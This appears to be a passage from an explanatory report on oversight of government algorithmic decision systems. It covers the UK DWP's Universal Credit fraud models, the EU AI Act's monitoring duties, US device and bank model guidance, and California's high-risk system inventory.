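The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses AI to identify suspicious claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. It used to suspend those claims while officials investigated, but it stopped doing so routinely after feedback from claimants and politicians, according to the BBC News report *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. A false alarm should now do much less damage, even if the software is no more accurate.

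The department also has a machine-learning model that flags risky requests for advance payments. In a letter to Parliament, the department reported that staff had reviewed and rejected about 7,000 of the flagged requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million. That count doesn't show how many genuine applicants the model flagged.

The DWP's own assessment, quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, found that the model was more likely to flag claimants aged 35 and over, although those flags were less likely to be correct. The department could detect this imbalance because of the human reviewers' decisions, but their review had not removed it. Age was the only protected characteristic for which the department could fully measure potential discrimination.

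IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the department was testing another model, which selects Universal Credit claims for review, and that staff will make every decision. The review programme already had a target of 5,930 full-time reviewers and had covered more than a million claims between 2022 and early 2025, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). People who distrust learned models recommend a limited test like this before wider use. HMRC, by contrast, changed its child benefit checks after the pilot without testing the new version.

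A test is useful only if the department measures the right things. In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, what proportion of the referrals proved correct, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), included none of these figures. It stated that the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That is consistent with the live test, since a review by staff is not a fraud investigation, but claimants the model selects still have to go through the review.

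If staff reviewed only the claims the model selected, the department would never learn about the errors the model missed. It could avoid this by also reviewing some claims chosen at random. Using 1% of a million reviews for this would give 10,000 random cases, enough to estimate the overall error rate to within a percentage point and to compare large groups of claimants.

### What the law asks for

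The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines two of the prescriptions. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to monitor it, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These duties make sense if a system's behaviour in use can differ from its behaviour in tests. Article 14 adds that overseers must be able to disregard or stop the system, and should be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. This provision reflects the worry about rigid rules, but the experiment with biased predictions gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough.

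The EU AI Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare and hiring. An organisation planning a deployment therefore needs to check which dates now apply to its system.

American device law is closer to the view that algorithms are dependable. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to get advance authorisation for planned changes to a medical device. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks them to describe the changes, set out a procedure for making and testing them, and assess their risks. A manufacturer might get permission to retrain a model every year if each version passes the same test. It then does not have to choose between a locked model that becomes outdated and one that changes without control. This approach assumes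 that people can foresee what kinds of change the device will need, but a pandemic may require one that the plan does not include.

American bank regulators were more distrustful. In guidance issued in 2011, they told banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers challenge those models, and regularly compare predictions with outcomes. The guidance covered fixed formulas as well as learned models. They also warned that a sound model can do harm if a bank misuses it. Making independent reviewers responsible for checking models is also a good remedy for the responsibility vacuum that Owens and colleagues found in hospitals.

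A California bill, SB 947, goes furthest in responding to the worry about rigid rules. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the legislature passed the bill and that it was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September. It would forbid employers to discipline or dismiss workers based solely on an automated system's output. Employers who relied primarily on such a system would need a person to corroborate the output. How well this protected workers would depend on what corroboration involves, since a manager who merely reads the output and agrees with it adds very little protection.

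### California's inventory

California also requires its state agencies to report their high-risk decision systems each year. For 2025 they reported six in use, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026).

| System | What it helps decide | How a person can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| CSRA, a score for risk of rearrest | Parole supervision and places on prison programmes | Appeal to the county that reported the criminal record |
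| COMPAS, an assessment of needs | Rehabilitation plans | Staff can override it |
| Parole violation and discharge tool | Sanctions and release from parole | Parole agents can override it if they give reasons |
| Proctorio | Whether a student cheated in an exam | Students can appeal |
| Turnitin's AI detector | Whether a student used AI to write an essay | Staff review before any discipline, then appeal |
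| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Which unemployment claims need more evidence | Staff review, then appeal to a judge |

*California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) points out that the state had reported no such systems a year earlier. *California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (Copeland and Glaberson, 2026) says the discovery of the six systems surprised no one. Each agency decides for itself whether its software fits the legal definition, and six agencies that first reported systems later withdrew them.

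The inventory lists many checks but gives few of their results, and some of the checks would not reveal a change in conditions. Before updating the CSRA program, the prisons department and a university run the algorithm separately and compare the outputs. This should catch programming mistakes like those in Colorado's benefits system, but it would not show that the score had begun to overstate the risk of arrest, because both copies would overstate it equally. The university has also revalidated the scoring program, and the department plans further contracts for this work. The inventory describes regular reviews for drift for only one system, which is still in development and uses an OpenAI model to judge whether cannabis packaging would appeal to children.

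The CSRA also has the most restrictive appeals process. The prisons department cannot change an automated score, so a prisoner who disputes one has to ask the county to correct the underlying record. This does not help someone whose record is accurate but whose score is too high because society has changed, as happened with the arrest predictions in Chicago. People with the highest score, 5, face stricter supervision on parole and cannot join the state's community re-entry programmes. The parole tool uses the same score to recommend sanctions and discharge. A parole agent can override the recommendation, but doing so does not change the score.
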